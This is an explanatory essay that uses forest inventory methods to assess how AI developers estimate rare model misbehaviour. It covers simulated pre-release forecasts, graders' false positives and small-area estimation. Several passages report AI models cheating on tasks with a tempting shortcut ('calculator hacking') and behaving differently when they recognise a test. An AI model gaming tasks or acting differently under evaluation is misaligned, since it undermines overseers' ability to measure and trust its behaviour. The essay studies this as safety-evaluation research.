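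The simulation beat Challenging Prompts on average (p = 0.047), but the team corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the result as confirmation. The forecasts the team registered before the release also scored better than Challenging Prompts, but the margin could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

OpenAI stresses that the simulation did better where it mattered most, in categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Its estimates were more accurate than the old rates in eight of those 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

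Before release, a developer would have had only the forecasts to go by. These implied a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's measured rates in eight categories, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but 5 out of 8 is much less reassuring than 12 out of 13.

To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, the team simulated the old model as well as the new one and compared the two simulations. This is better than comparing the new model's simulation with the old model's measured rate, because the same bias affects both simulations and mostly cancels. For harassment, the measured rate for GPT-5.2 was 56.0 per 100,000, but the simulated rate was 37.6. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, so almost all of the apparent fall from 56.0 to 36.5 came from the bias. Foresters use permanent plots partly for a similar reason.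 Measuring the same trees twice shows growth more clearly than comparing two separate samples, because many of the differences between plots cancel.

### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

Sampling error cannot explain why the forecast rate of calculator hacking, 1.7 per 100,000, was so far below the measured rate of 35.2. The forecast corresponds to about three occurrences in roughly 200,000 simulated replies, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. At the measured rate, the simulation should have produced about 70 occurrences.

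The team considered two other sources of error. The simulated setting may differ from the real product, which it calls a lack of environment fidelity, or users may start different kinds of conversation once the new model is out. To separate them, it ran GPT-5.4 on conversation openings from GPT-5.4's own deployment as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

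forecast / measured rate = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / measured rate).

The model stays the same in both ratios. The first isolates the change in conversations because the simulated setting also stays the same, and the second isolates the change in setting because the population of conversations does.

With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Flaws in the copy must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects that such errors arose mainly because it generated the replies with different software from the real product, which it says it has since fixed. Calculator hacking also needs a browser tool, so a mismatch in how the tool works could easily suppress it.

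In forestry terms, the crew measured the right plots under the wrong conditions. The usual standard error doesn't include the resulting error, so a developer needs to run the simulation on a model already in service and check how far the estimated rate is from the actual one.

It makes sense that the change in conversations mattered less here. The releases came a few months apart in the same product, so people probably asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2. But the simulation had to reproduce web searches and other tools whose results change from day to day.

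This problem is harder for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. One coding session can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. Rebuilding everything the original model had access to may be impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

The team had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only connections to some network services. A separate model then judged which of two sessions, one real and one simulated, was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model worked without these aids and 49.5%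 when it had them, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, and a more capable model under test might detect flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions provides stronger evidence, because it gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones.

### Conversations that could not enter the sample

The study's sampling frame leaves out a great deal of use. Besides conversations with file attachments and those of users who do not share their data, it excludes Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, employees' conversations, Codex, and the API through which other companies' software calls the models. (The coding experiment above was separate.)

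These gaps may not matter much for estimating how often a model invents facts, but they could matter a great deal for dangerous uses. Someone automating a cyberattack would probably use the API or a coding agent, and a cautious person asking about weapons might choose a Temporary Chat or switch off data sharing.

Suppose the frame covers 70% of use and a behaviour occurs there once in 100,000 replies. If the rate in the other 30% is ten times higher, the overall rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 per 100,000. No one could detect this difference from the sample. As McRoberts and colleagues advise for unreachable land, the OpenAI team says its rates best represent the part of use it could sample.

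The categories are also a poor fit for dangerous capabilities. None of the 20 is specific to biological weapons or hacking. The closest are help with violent crime and help with non-violent crime, each of which combines minor and catastrophic help. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.9 per 100,000 for violent crime therefore does not measure how often the model gave help that could have killed many people.

Even with the right categories and a complete frame, the worst behaviours may be too rare to find. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at that rate would have a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 simulated replies. One that occurs once in ten million would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replies. The team suggests sampling risky conversations more heavily, and recommends keeping adversarial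 tests for these rare behaviours.

The threshold for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour is higher still, at 2.86 per 100,000 replies. The team assumed that its audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in a sample. In 700,000 replies, a behaviour at the threshold rate should appear about 20 times, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. The team allowed for up to ten new types, so the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. By comparison, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.43 per 100,000 when a specific behaviour never appears and the grader misses nothing.

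The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. This suggests that no new type is more common than about 3 per 100,000, provided that the audit catches every type that appears ten times. The evidence that it does is thin, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before the release of GPT-5.1.

### A public substitute for private logs

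Outside researchers cannot sample OpenAI's logs, so the team tested whether a public collection, WildChat, would work instead. It contains about a million conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team drew 100,000 conversations at random and had newer models write the last reply in each. This is like a forester sampling woodland that its owners volunteered for study a few years ago.

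Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly ranked which of two models would have the higher rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for such an old sample of volunteers, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model.

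Some errors were much larger than average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. WildChat is of little use for predicting rates in those six categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

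Outsiders face another handicap, because companies generally do not publish the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Some of the graders use this reasoning to tell whether a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning, the average error for the deception-like categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for hiding uncertainty roughly tripled.

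Unlike private logs, a public frame allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating high-stakes test scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.973). This does not establish that ordinary chats reveal how models behave when the stakes are high, because, as the researchers point out, the Petri scores may mostly reflect ordinary failings, such as poor handling of uncertainty. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

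### Conversations change after release

Private logs can also be out of date, though less so than WildChat. For GPT-5.4, the conversation openings dated from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, a period that includes the winter holidays. The team measured the real rates from 12 to 26 March, so its forecasts assumed that people would use ChatGPT in March much as they had in December and January.

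Rates can shift considerably even while the model stays the same. The team found that in the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though in the categories with the largest swings, they varied more between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the product, such as new standing instructions to the model. The team tentatively concluded that future simulations should use the most recent conversations, even though these would cover less of the year.

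Even recent logs will lack the longer and harder jobs that people give a more capable model once they have it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something similar during limited internal use of a model that could work on a problem for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. It used the failures to build new tests before restoring limited access. In forestry terms, the company found a new type of forest only by letting people into it, and a staged release kept the number of people small.

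### Secret plots and recognisable tests

The American inventory keeps its plot locations confidential partly to protect the sample. An owner who knew which patch the government measured might spare its trees or clear them early, and the plot would then no longer represent the land around it. Secrecy can't be complete, because crews need permission to enter private land. An inventory can check for this problem by comparing permanent plots with temporary ones that crews visit only once. Sweden's inventory uses both kinds. If people treated permanent plots differently, measurements from the two groups would gradually diverge.

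An AI model may behave differently when a request looks like a test, whereas in a forest only the people who manage the trees can react to the sampling. To find out how recognisable various tests are, the OpenAI team gave complete transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests as evaluations. The traditional tests were recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

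The team also searched the models' reasoning for signs that they had noticed a test. Reasoning about oversight, such as what an evaluator might want, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and 0.8% to 76% of transcripts from the traditional tests. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test were rarer, appearing in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. With about 300,000 conversations in each group, that is roughly 54 remarks versus 21, which is a larger gap than chance would normally produce. So the simulation still differs from real use in some way, even if people reading the transcripts can't see the difference.

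If recognising a test always made a model behave better, developers could treat their test results as a lower limit on misbehaviour. A quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence of such an effect. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a tempting way to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

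The bias can also go the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. A model that wrongly guesses the purpose of a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

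A developer cannot correct for this with a single factor, and may not even know the direction of the effect. cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's reviewers found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic reports little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

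Sampling real conversations avoids most of this problem, but it works best when the conversations stay private. Once a collection such as WildChat is public, developers may train models on it, and those models may then behave differently on its conversations than on new ones. The Forest Service handles a similar conflict by publishing its measurements but not the exact plot locations. OpenAI likewise publishes rates but not the conversations, which protects users and the sample but means outsiders can't repeat the estimate.

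## How errors in tree volume equations and automated graders enter the total

Forest inventories predict each tree's volume from its diameter and height. They routinely treat these predictions as exact, which makes the standard errors of their totals somewhat too small. AI testers make the same simplification when they treat the share of replies flagged by an automated grader as the rate of misbehaviour. This usually does little harm in forestry, but when an AI behaviour is rare, wrongly flagged replies can outnumber the real cases.

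### How foresters trace the error

To make a volume equation, researchers measure a sample of trees in detail, often after felling them, and fit a formula to the results. A common form is

V = a Dᵇ Hᶜ,

where V is the volume, D the diameter and H the height. The parameters a, b and c take whatever values best fit the sampled trees, which foresters call the calibration trees.

An error budget lists each source of error in a total and how much it contributes. Sampling is one source, and the equation brings four more:

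- Crews misjudge diameters and heights.
- The parameters are uncertain because they come from a limited number of trees.
- Trees with the same diameter and height still differ in volume, which statisticians call residual scatter.
- The formula may have the wrong shape, or the calibration trees may be unlike those in the inventory.

McRoberts and Westfall (2015), in *Propagating uncertainty through individual tree volume model predictions to large-area volume estimates*, followed the first three through an inventory of part of Minnesota. They had 2,178 plots with 50,176 trees, and an equation fitted to 2,398 other trees. They left out the fourth because the equation fitted its calibration trees very closely. Their method was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random errors added:

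1. Draw one set of parameters at random from the range that the calibration trees allow. (Refitting the equation to random resamples of those trees gives the range.)
2. Give every tree in the inventory its own random error in diameter and height. The size of these errors reflects the inventory's standards for crews, which require 95% of diameters to be within 0.5% of the truth and 90% of heights to be within 10%.
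3. Calculate each tree's volume with the parameters from step 1 and add a random residual.
4. Add up the trees on each plot, then calculate the average volume per hectare and its sampling variance in the usual way.

They repeated these steps 5,000 times. The total variance is essentially the average sampling variance from step 4 plus the variance among the 5,000 averages.

Without strata, including all three errors raised the standard error only from 1.69 to 1.71 cubic metres per hectare, on an estimated average of 90.17. The increase was 3.6% with two strata, 9.2% with four and 14.8% with eight, where the standard error rose from 0.54 to 0.62. McRoberts and Westfall made these strata by sorting the plots by their predicted volumes. Real strata would separate the plots by volume less cleanly, so the errors would raise the standard error by slightly less.

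Stratification reduced the sampling error but not the error from the volume equation. The squares of independent errors add, so with eight strata the equation contributed √(0.62² − 0.54²), or about 0.3 cubic metres per hectare. It contributed roughly the same amount in the other cases.

Almost none of that 0.3 came from mistakes in measuring trees, and even much larger errors in measuring height made little difference. McRoberts and Westfall varied the parameters and the residual scatter together, but they expect the parameters to matter more for the total. Residual and measurement errors differ from tree to tree and largely cancel, while an error in the parameters affects every tree. If the predicted volumes of 50,176 trees of equal size are each wrong by about 15%, independently of one another, the error of the total is 15% divided by √50,176, or 0.07%. If the parameters make every volume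 1% too high, the total is 1% too high no matter how many trees the crews measure.

### Why studies disagree about the equation

In most studies, equation error is small compared with sampling error. McRoberts and Westfall (2014), in *Effects of uncertainty in model predictions of individual tree volume*, found that equation error had little effect in north-eastern Minnesota when the equations were based on an average of at least 100 trees per species and explained at least 95% of the variation in volume.

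Westfall, Radtke and colleagues (2025), in *Model error propagation in a compatible tree volume, biomass, and carbon prediction*, studied white pine in Vermont, where the inventory had only 864 of these trees on 1,124 plots. Sampling error was therefore large, and errors in the equations added just 0.2% to 0.4% to the standard error of stem volume. Branch biomass varies more, and researchers had weighed branches on only 338 trees, so errors in the equations added about 4% to its standard error.

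Results for spruce in the Norwegian inventory were similar. In *Quantifying the Model-Related Variability of Biomass Stock and Change Estimates*, Breidenbach, Antón-Fernández and colleagues concluded that improving precision should start with reducing the sampling error. But assumptions about residual scatter influenced the estimated five-year change in biomass much more than the estimated amount. Harvests strongly affect the change, and crews recorded them on few plots. Errors have less chance to cancel when a few plots largely determine an estimate. Estimates of rare AI behaviour have the same weakness.

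A study of spruce biomass in Romania seems to contradict this. In *Accommodating heteroscedasticity in allometric biomass models*, Dutcă, McRoberts and colleagues report that including equation error raised standard errors by 44% to 59%. They had only 243 plots, which should have made the equation matter less, because a small sample has a large sampling error. Their 503 calibration trees came from several countries, which may explain some of the increase, but most of it appears to come from how they combined the errors. Each repetition of their simulation drew a new random sample of plots, so the variance among repetitions already included the sampling error, and the final formula added it again.

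Counting the sampling variance twice multiplies the standard error by √2, an increase of 41% even with a perfect equation. Removing the duplicate leaves an increase of roughly 3% to 6% for most of the fitting methods, and 23% for one. The results then fit together, as these calculations from the published figures show:

| Estimate | Sampling error (% of estimate) | Equation error (% of estimate) | Increase in standard error |
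|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, volume, no strata | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Minnesota, volume, eight strata | 0.6 | 0.3 | 15% |
| Vermont white pine, stem volume | 10.7 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| Vermont white pine, branch biomass | 11.6 | 3.4 | 4% |
| Romanian spruce, biomass, most methods, duplicate removed | 4.4 | about 1.3 | 3–6% |

None of these simulations tests whether the equation is the right one, and the choice of equation can matter more than everything in the table. In Romania, an equation based on diameter alone gave about 3.5% more biomass than one that also used height. The United States recently adopted new national equations, which raised the estimated biomass of its forests by 14.6%, from 30.28 billion to 34.71 billion tons, according to Northern Arizona University's *Revolutionizing what we understand about America's forests*. The U.S. Forest Service reports only a small increase in volume.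 A standard error calculated from the plots would not have shown that the biomass estimate could change this much.

### How a grader's mistakes swamp a rare behaviour

The grader plays the same role in AI testing as the volume equation does in forestry. It makes two kinds of mistakes, missing replies that show the dangerous capability and flagging harmless ones. **Sensitivity** is the share of replies showing the capability that it flags. **Specificity** is the share of harmless replies that it does not flag, and one minus the specificity is the false-positive rate.

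If p is the true rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then real cases contribute ps to the flagged share and harmless replies contribute (1 − p)(1 − c). The flagged share is therefore

r = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c).

Solving for the true rate gives

p = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Medical researchers have used it for decades to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders.

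Suppose 10 in every 100,000 replies show a dangerous behaviour. The grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. In 100,000 replies, it will flag 9 dangerous replies and about 100 harmless ones, or 109 in all. About 92% of the flags are false, and the flagged share is about 11 times the true rate.

False positives are less of a problem in forest inventories than in automated grading. Even a bad volume equation gives zero for a plot without trees, so its error is roughly proportional to the volume of wood. A grader can mark a harmless reply as misbehaviour, and the rarer the misbehaviour, the more harmless replies there are to mark wrongly.

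The correction recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000 only if the developer knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.08% instead of 0.10%, the corrected estimate is 32 per 100,000, and if the developer believes it is 0.12%, the estimate is minus 12. An error of 0.02 percentage points moves the estimate by about 22 per 100,000, more than twice the true rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets negative estimates to zero. That is sensible, but a zero obtained this way is not evidence that the behaviour is absent.

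By contrast, the grader's sensitivity has little effect on the estimate here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of 11 per 100,000 instead of 10.

People would have to check about 25,000 harmless replies to estimate the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, and about three million to get the resulting error in the corrected rate down to 2 per 100,000. Running more tests through the grader doesn't make up for checking too few replies. With 25,000 checked replies and 100,000 machine-graded ones, sampling contributes an error of about 12 per 100,000 and uncertainty in the false-positive rate contributes 22, for a combined error of 25. Grading ten million replies by machine would reduce the sampling error to about 1, but the combined error would still be 22, which is a more extreme form of the Minnesota result.

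The flagged share sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because false flags can't outnumber all flags. OpenAI's grader marked 4.6 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies as extremism, so it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless reply in 20,000 for that category. That limit is far below the false-positive rate of the grader in the example, but it doesn't rule out that most of the 4.6 flags are mistakes.

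A tester can propagate these errors much as foresters do. The peer-review study used a classifier to decide whether comments by two reviewers were similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers resampled the papers, drew new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rate. They resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper are not independent. They estimated specificity from 94 pairs of comments, three of which the classifier got wrong, so the false-positive rate of 3.2% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. That precision may be adequate when many pairs are similar, but it would be far too low for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies.

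### Correcting machine grades with human labels

Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity separately, a tester can measure the grader's average error directly. The grader labels a large random sample, people label a small one that the grader has also labelled, and the tester subtracts the average difference between the two:

estimate = share flagged in the large sample − average of (machine label − human label) in the small sample.

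Survey statisticians call this **model-assisted estimation**, and machine learning researchers call closely related methods **prediction-powered inference**. Foresters do the same when they predict the wood in every cell of a satellite or laser map and correct the average with field plots. Even a badly biased grader doesn't bias the result if people label a random subsample correctly.

With n machine-graded replies and m human-labelled ones, the variance is

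r(1 − r)/n + d/m,

where d is the variance of the difference between machine and human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive this formula and prove that the method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. More machine grading shrinks only the first term. The second falls only if people label more replies or the grader improves.

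The method works well when the behaviour is common. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests it on 568 conversations that experts had labelled risky or safe. An AI grader overstated the share of risky conversations by about 13 percentage points, and its labels correlated at 0.59 with the experts'. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels and used those 100 to correct the rest.

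The saving in human labels depends on the square of the correlation, ρ². *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study that would otherwise need N human labels still needs at least N(1 − ρ²), however many replies a machine grades. With a ρ² of 0.70, 65 human labels plus 2,000 machine grades are as good as 200 human labels alone. Kim's formula implies that, with the machine grades added, the 100 expert labels on risky conversations were as good as about 140 alone.

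For a rare behaviour, ρ² is roughly the sensitivity times the share of flags that are correct. In the example, that is 0.9 × 0.083, or about 0.07, so the grader would save only 7% of the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a grader is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By that standard, the example's grader is too poor to use, even with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.011% for ρ² to reach 0.4.

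The choice of method matters a great deal here. Suppose the developer has a million machine-graded replies and people can label 10,000. The true rate is still 10 per 100,000:

| Method | Standard error (per 100,000) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 36 |
| Subtracting the grader's average error | 32 |
| Human labels alone | 10 |
| Subtracting a scaled-down version of the grader's error | 9.6 |
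| People check every flag and a random sample of unflagged replies | 3.5 |

Both standard corrections give worse estimates than ignoring the grader, because its false flags vary far more than the behaviour itself and the corrections add that variation to the estimate. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, avoids this by giving the grader's labels less weight. The best weight in this example is about 0.08, close to the chance that a flag is real. But 10,000 random human labels would contain about one real case on average, too few for the developer to estimate this weight reliably.

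The last method does better because people look where the grader is most often wrong. The grader flags about 1,090 of the million replies. People check all of those, which removes the false positives, and use their other 8,910 labels to look for missed cases among the unflagged replies. Flagged and unflagged replies are therefore two strata. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) applies Neyman allocation to human labels, using the standard deviation of the grader's error in each stratum. In this example, people following that rule would check about 870 flagged replies, so checking all of them is close to the best plan.

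The small standard error can be misleading, because there is a 91% chance that the 8,910 unflagged replies will contain no missed case. The developer would then report about 9 per 100,000, but the rule of three allows for up to another 34 per 100,000 that the grader missed. Checking the flagged replies shows how many are real cases but reveals little about how many the grader missed.

Testers who already stratify by a grader's score may need no further correction. In their study of human grading budgets, Liu and colleagues divided answers into ten strata by machine score. The best fixed correction then reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main comparisons, because stratification had already captured most of the useful information in the scores.

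### Errors that all the tests share

As the number of tests grows, the grader's random mistakes on individual replies average out, and so do chance differences in which replies enter the sample. A wrong value for the grader's false-positive rate does not average out, because the developer applies it to every reply, just as the same volume equation parameters are applied to every tree. Error from a test setting that differs from the real product does not average out either.

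Mistakes in the human labels can be shared too. If people miss 20% of real cases, even a perfectly executed correction will give a rate of 8 per 100,000 instead of 10. Rare behaviours are especially prone to this error, because people who search through many harmless items tend to miss the occasional real one. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this effect on a medical crowdsourcing platform. Workers received feedback on practice images, and the share of real cases among these varied between 20% and 50%, while the share among the unlabelled images stayed at 20%. They conclude that employers can reduce misses by adjusting the share in the practice images, asking workers for probabilities instead of yes or no, and recalibrating the answers. An AI tester could similarly mix known cases of the behaviour into the replies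 that people review, and leave them out when calculating the rate.

High agreement between the grader and people is not much reassurance either. The grader in the example gives the right label 99.9% of the time, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

Comparing two models can cancel a grader's error, but only if the error is the same for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, both AI graders tested were much less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Applying a grader's error rates on one model's answers to the other model led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

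Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity plus specificity minus one, because errors in the correction grow as that number shrinks. This check is useful for common outcomes but not enough for rare ones. The grader in the example scores 0.899 out of a possible 1, yet its corrected estimates are still unusable. If its false-positive rate were 0.10% on an old model's replies and 0.12% on a new model's, perhaps because the new model discusses sensitive subjects in more detail, the new model would appear to misbehave an extra 22 times per 100,000 replies. A developer who compares two models on a rare behaviour therefore needs people to check the flags for both.

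## What homogeneity means for forest stands and for families of tasks

Calling a forest stand or a family of tasks homogeneous can involve several assumptions. Some of these only make the estimate less precise if they are false, while others make it wrong in a way that the standard error does not reflect.

A tester who draws tasks at random from the whole population does not need the tasks to be alike, but one who selects them another way has to assume they are alike in some way.

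| Assumption | Where a tester relies on it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a stratum are alike | Stratified sampling | The standard error is larger, but there is no bias |
| Untested families resemble tested ones | Estimates for families with few or no tests | A bias that the standard error may not include |
| Benchmark questions are interchangeable with others of their kind | Generalising from a benchmark | The estimate describes a different population |
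| Results within a family are independent | The ordinary formula for the standard error | The standard error is too small |
| Every task in a family has the same rate | Treating the family's average as the risk of each task | The tester misjudges who can obtain the behaviour, and how easily |

### Strata can be mixed

Scott and colleagues' estimators for the American inventory stay unbiased when strata are mixed. The plots in a stratum are a random sample of it, so their mean is correct on average whatever grows there. For example, the errors in the Arizona forest map did not bias the total.

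The same is true of classes of tasks, even in an extreme case. Suppose the classifier in the earlier three-class example had assigned conversations to classes at random, so that each class had the overall rate of 0.154%. The estimate would still be correct on average under either allocation. With tests in proportion to use, the standard error would rise only from 0.038 to 0.039 percentage points. With the Neyman allocation it would rise from 0.018 to 0.051, because the class with 90% of use would get only half of the tests.

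This protection depends on drawing tasks at random within each class. A tester who instead picks a few typical tasks assumes the class is as uniform as a plantation of spruces that are all the same age.

### Estimating a county with few plots

Some counties have too few plots for a useful estimate of their own. Statisticians call such a county a **small area**, and *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (2026) defines the term by the size of the sample, not the size of the land. Foresters have two imperfect estimates for a small area:

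- The **direct estimate** uses only the county's own plots. It is unbiased but imprecise.
- The **synthetic estimate** uses a relationship fitted across many counties, such as how wood volume rises with the height of the trees in aerial images. Analysts apply it to the images of this county. The result is usually more precise, but it is biased if the county departs from the general pattern.

The synthetic estimate requires no plots in the area. Saarela (2015), in *Use of remotely sensed auxiliary data for improving sample-based forest inventories*, gives the example of models built from national inventory data and applied to single stands. This works only if unsampled stands resemble sampled ones that look the same in the images.

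The usual compromise is the **Fay–Herriot estimator**, which two statisticians published in 1979 as a way to estimate incomes in small places:

estimate = γ × direct + (1 − γ) × synthetic, with γ = σ² / (σ² + v).

Here v is the sampling variance of the direct estimate, and σ² is the variance of the counties' true values around their synthetic estimates. A county with many plots has a small v, so the direct estimate gets most of the weight. A county without plots gets the synthetic estimate alone.

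*Increased Precision in County-Level Volume Estimates* (Cao, Dettmann and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 295 counties in North Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia, using tree heights from aerial photographs. The median county had 50 plots, 31 of them forested. Standard errors were on average 30% lower than those of direct estimates in North Carolina and 19% lower in each of the other two states. In North Carolina, direct estimates would have needed more than twice as many forested plots to reach the same precision.

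These gains are calculated from the statistical model's own estimate of its error, so they are only as reliable as the model. Most of the counties with the least precise direct estimates, those with standard errors above 30%, gained less than their state's average. This is probably because they have little wood. Their errors are large as percentages but small in cubic metres, and the weights depend on cubic metres.

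Goerndt, Monleon and Temesgen (2013), in *Small-Area Estimation of County-Level Forest Attributes*, had a better check on the errors. They studied 12 counties and parts of counties in Oregon, each with 33 to 79 plots, and treated the estimate from all of an area's plots as the truth. They then drew smaller samples 500 times and compared several estimates with that truth. For wood volume, the average errors were as follows, with the composite that had the least bias overall:

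| Estimate | Error with 20% of the plots | Error with 40% of the plots |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| Synthetic | 21.1% | 19.6% |
| Composite | 21.8% | 15.5% |

Doubling the sample greatly improved the direct estimate but hardly changed the synthetic one, because most of the synthetic estimate's error was bias. The synthetic estimate was the most precise in counties close to the general pattern, but not in the others. The test somewhat favours the direct estimate because its plots also helped to define the true values.

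A compromise can be less accurate than the direct estimate in an unusual county. Suppose a county has 300 cubic metres of wood per hectare, but the prediction from its images is 200. The direct estimate has a standard error of 60, and counties typically differ from their predictions by 40. Then γ, the weight on the direct estimate, is 1,600 / (1,600 + 3,600), or 0.31, and the compromise averages 231, which is 69 too low. Its total error, combining bias and sampling error, is about 72, compared with 60 for the direct estimate, yet the error calculated from the statistical model would be only 33.

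With these figures, the compromise is more accurate than the direct estimate in any county whose actual volume is within about 82 cubic metres per hectare of its prediction. If the differences follow a bell curve, this includes 96% of counties. The method therefore works well for a table of all counties but poorly for finding an exceptional one.

*Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) traces the problem to γ, which is the same for every area with the same sampling variance. The formula therefore moves a truly unusual county toward its prediction by the same fraction as it moves an ordinary county with an unlucky sample. A horseshoe prior replaces the bell curve with one that places most areas very close to their predictions and a few far away, so large departures shrink less.

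### Estimating a family of tasks from other families

Researchers have begun to use the same methods for AI models. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of language models on individual topics. On multiple-choice questions, the compromise estimate's average squared error was 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the synthetic estimate's. A 30% reduction in squared error reduces the standard error by about 16%, slightly less than the gains in Tennessee and Virginia. On one collection of written-answer tasks, where most families had plenty of questions, the compromise estimate's squared error was 60% higher than the direct estimate's.

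Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show where the gains come from. They had Microsoft phi-4's answers to 9,324 questions of 34 types, and estimated its accuracy on each type from a random 10% of the questions, about 27 per type. The direct estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. A Fay–Herriot model that only pulled every type's estimate toward the overall average barely reduced that error.

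The error fell to 6.7 points when the researchers added the share of earlier AI models that had answered each type's questions correctly. It fell to 5.9 when they also used this measure for individual questions and grouped related types. The researchers needed a measure that predicted how families differ, as tree height does for counties, because simply assuming that families were alike helped little.

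Such a measure can be hard to choose. Kawano and colleagues also tried using the answers of two older AI models, one of them a specialist in mathematics. The two models' answers predicted phi-4's results on single questions about equally well. But for whole types of question, the general model's answers lowered the Fay–Herriot error to 7.2 points and the specialist's only to 7.8, because the specialist did well on mathematics and badly at following instructions.

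For misbehaviour, a developer could use the previous model's rates as the predictor, which worked fairly well for GPT-5.4. But those rates are a poor guide to a capability that the previous model lacked, and a family of tasks in which a new model first becomes dangerous is the kind of exception that the method handles badly.

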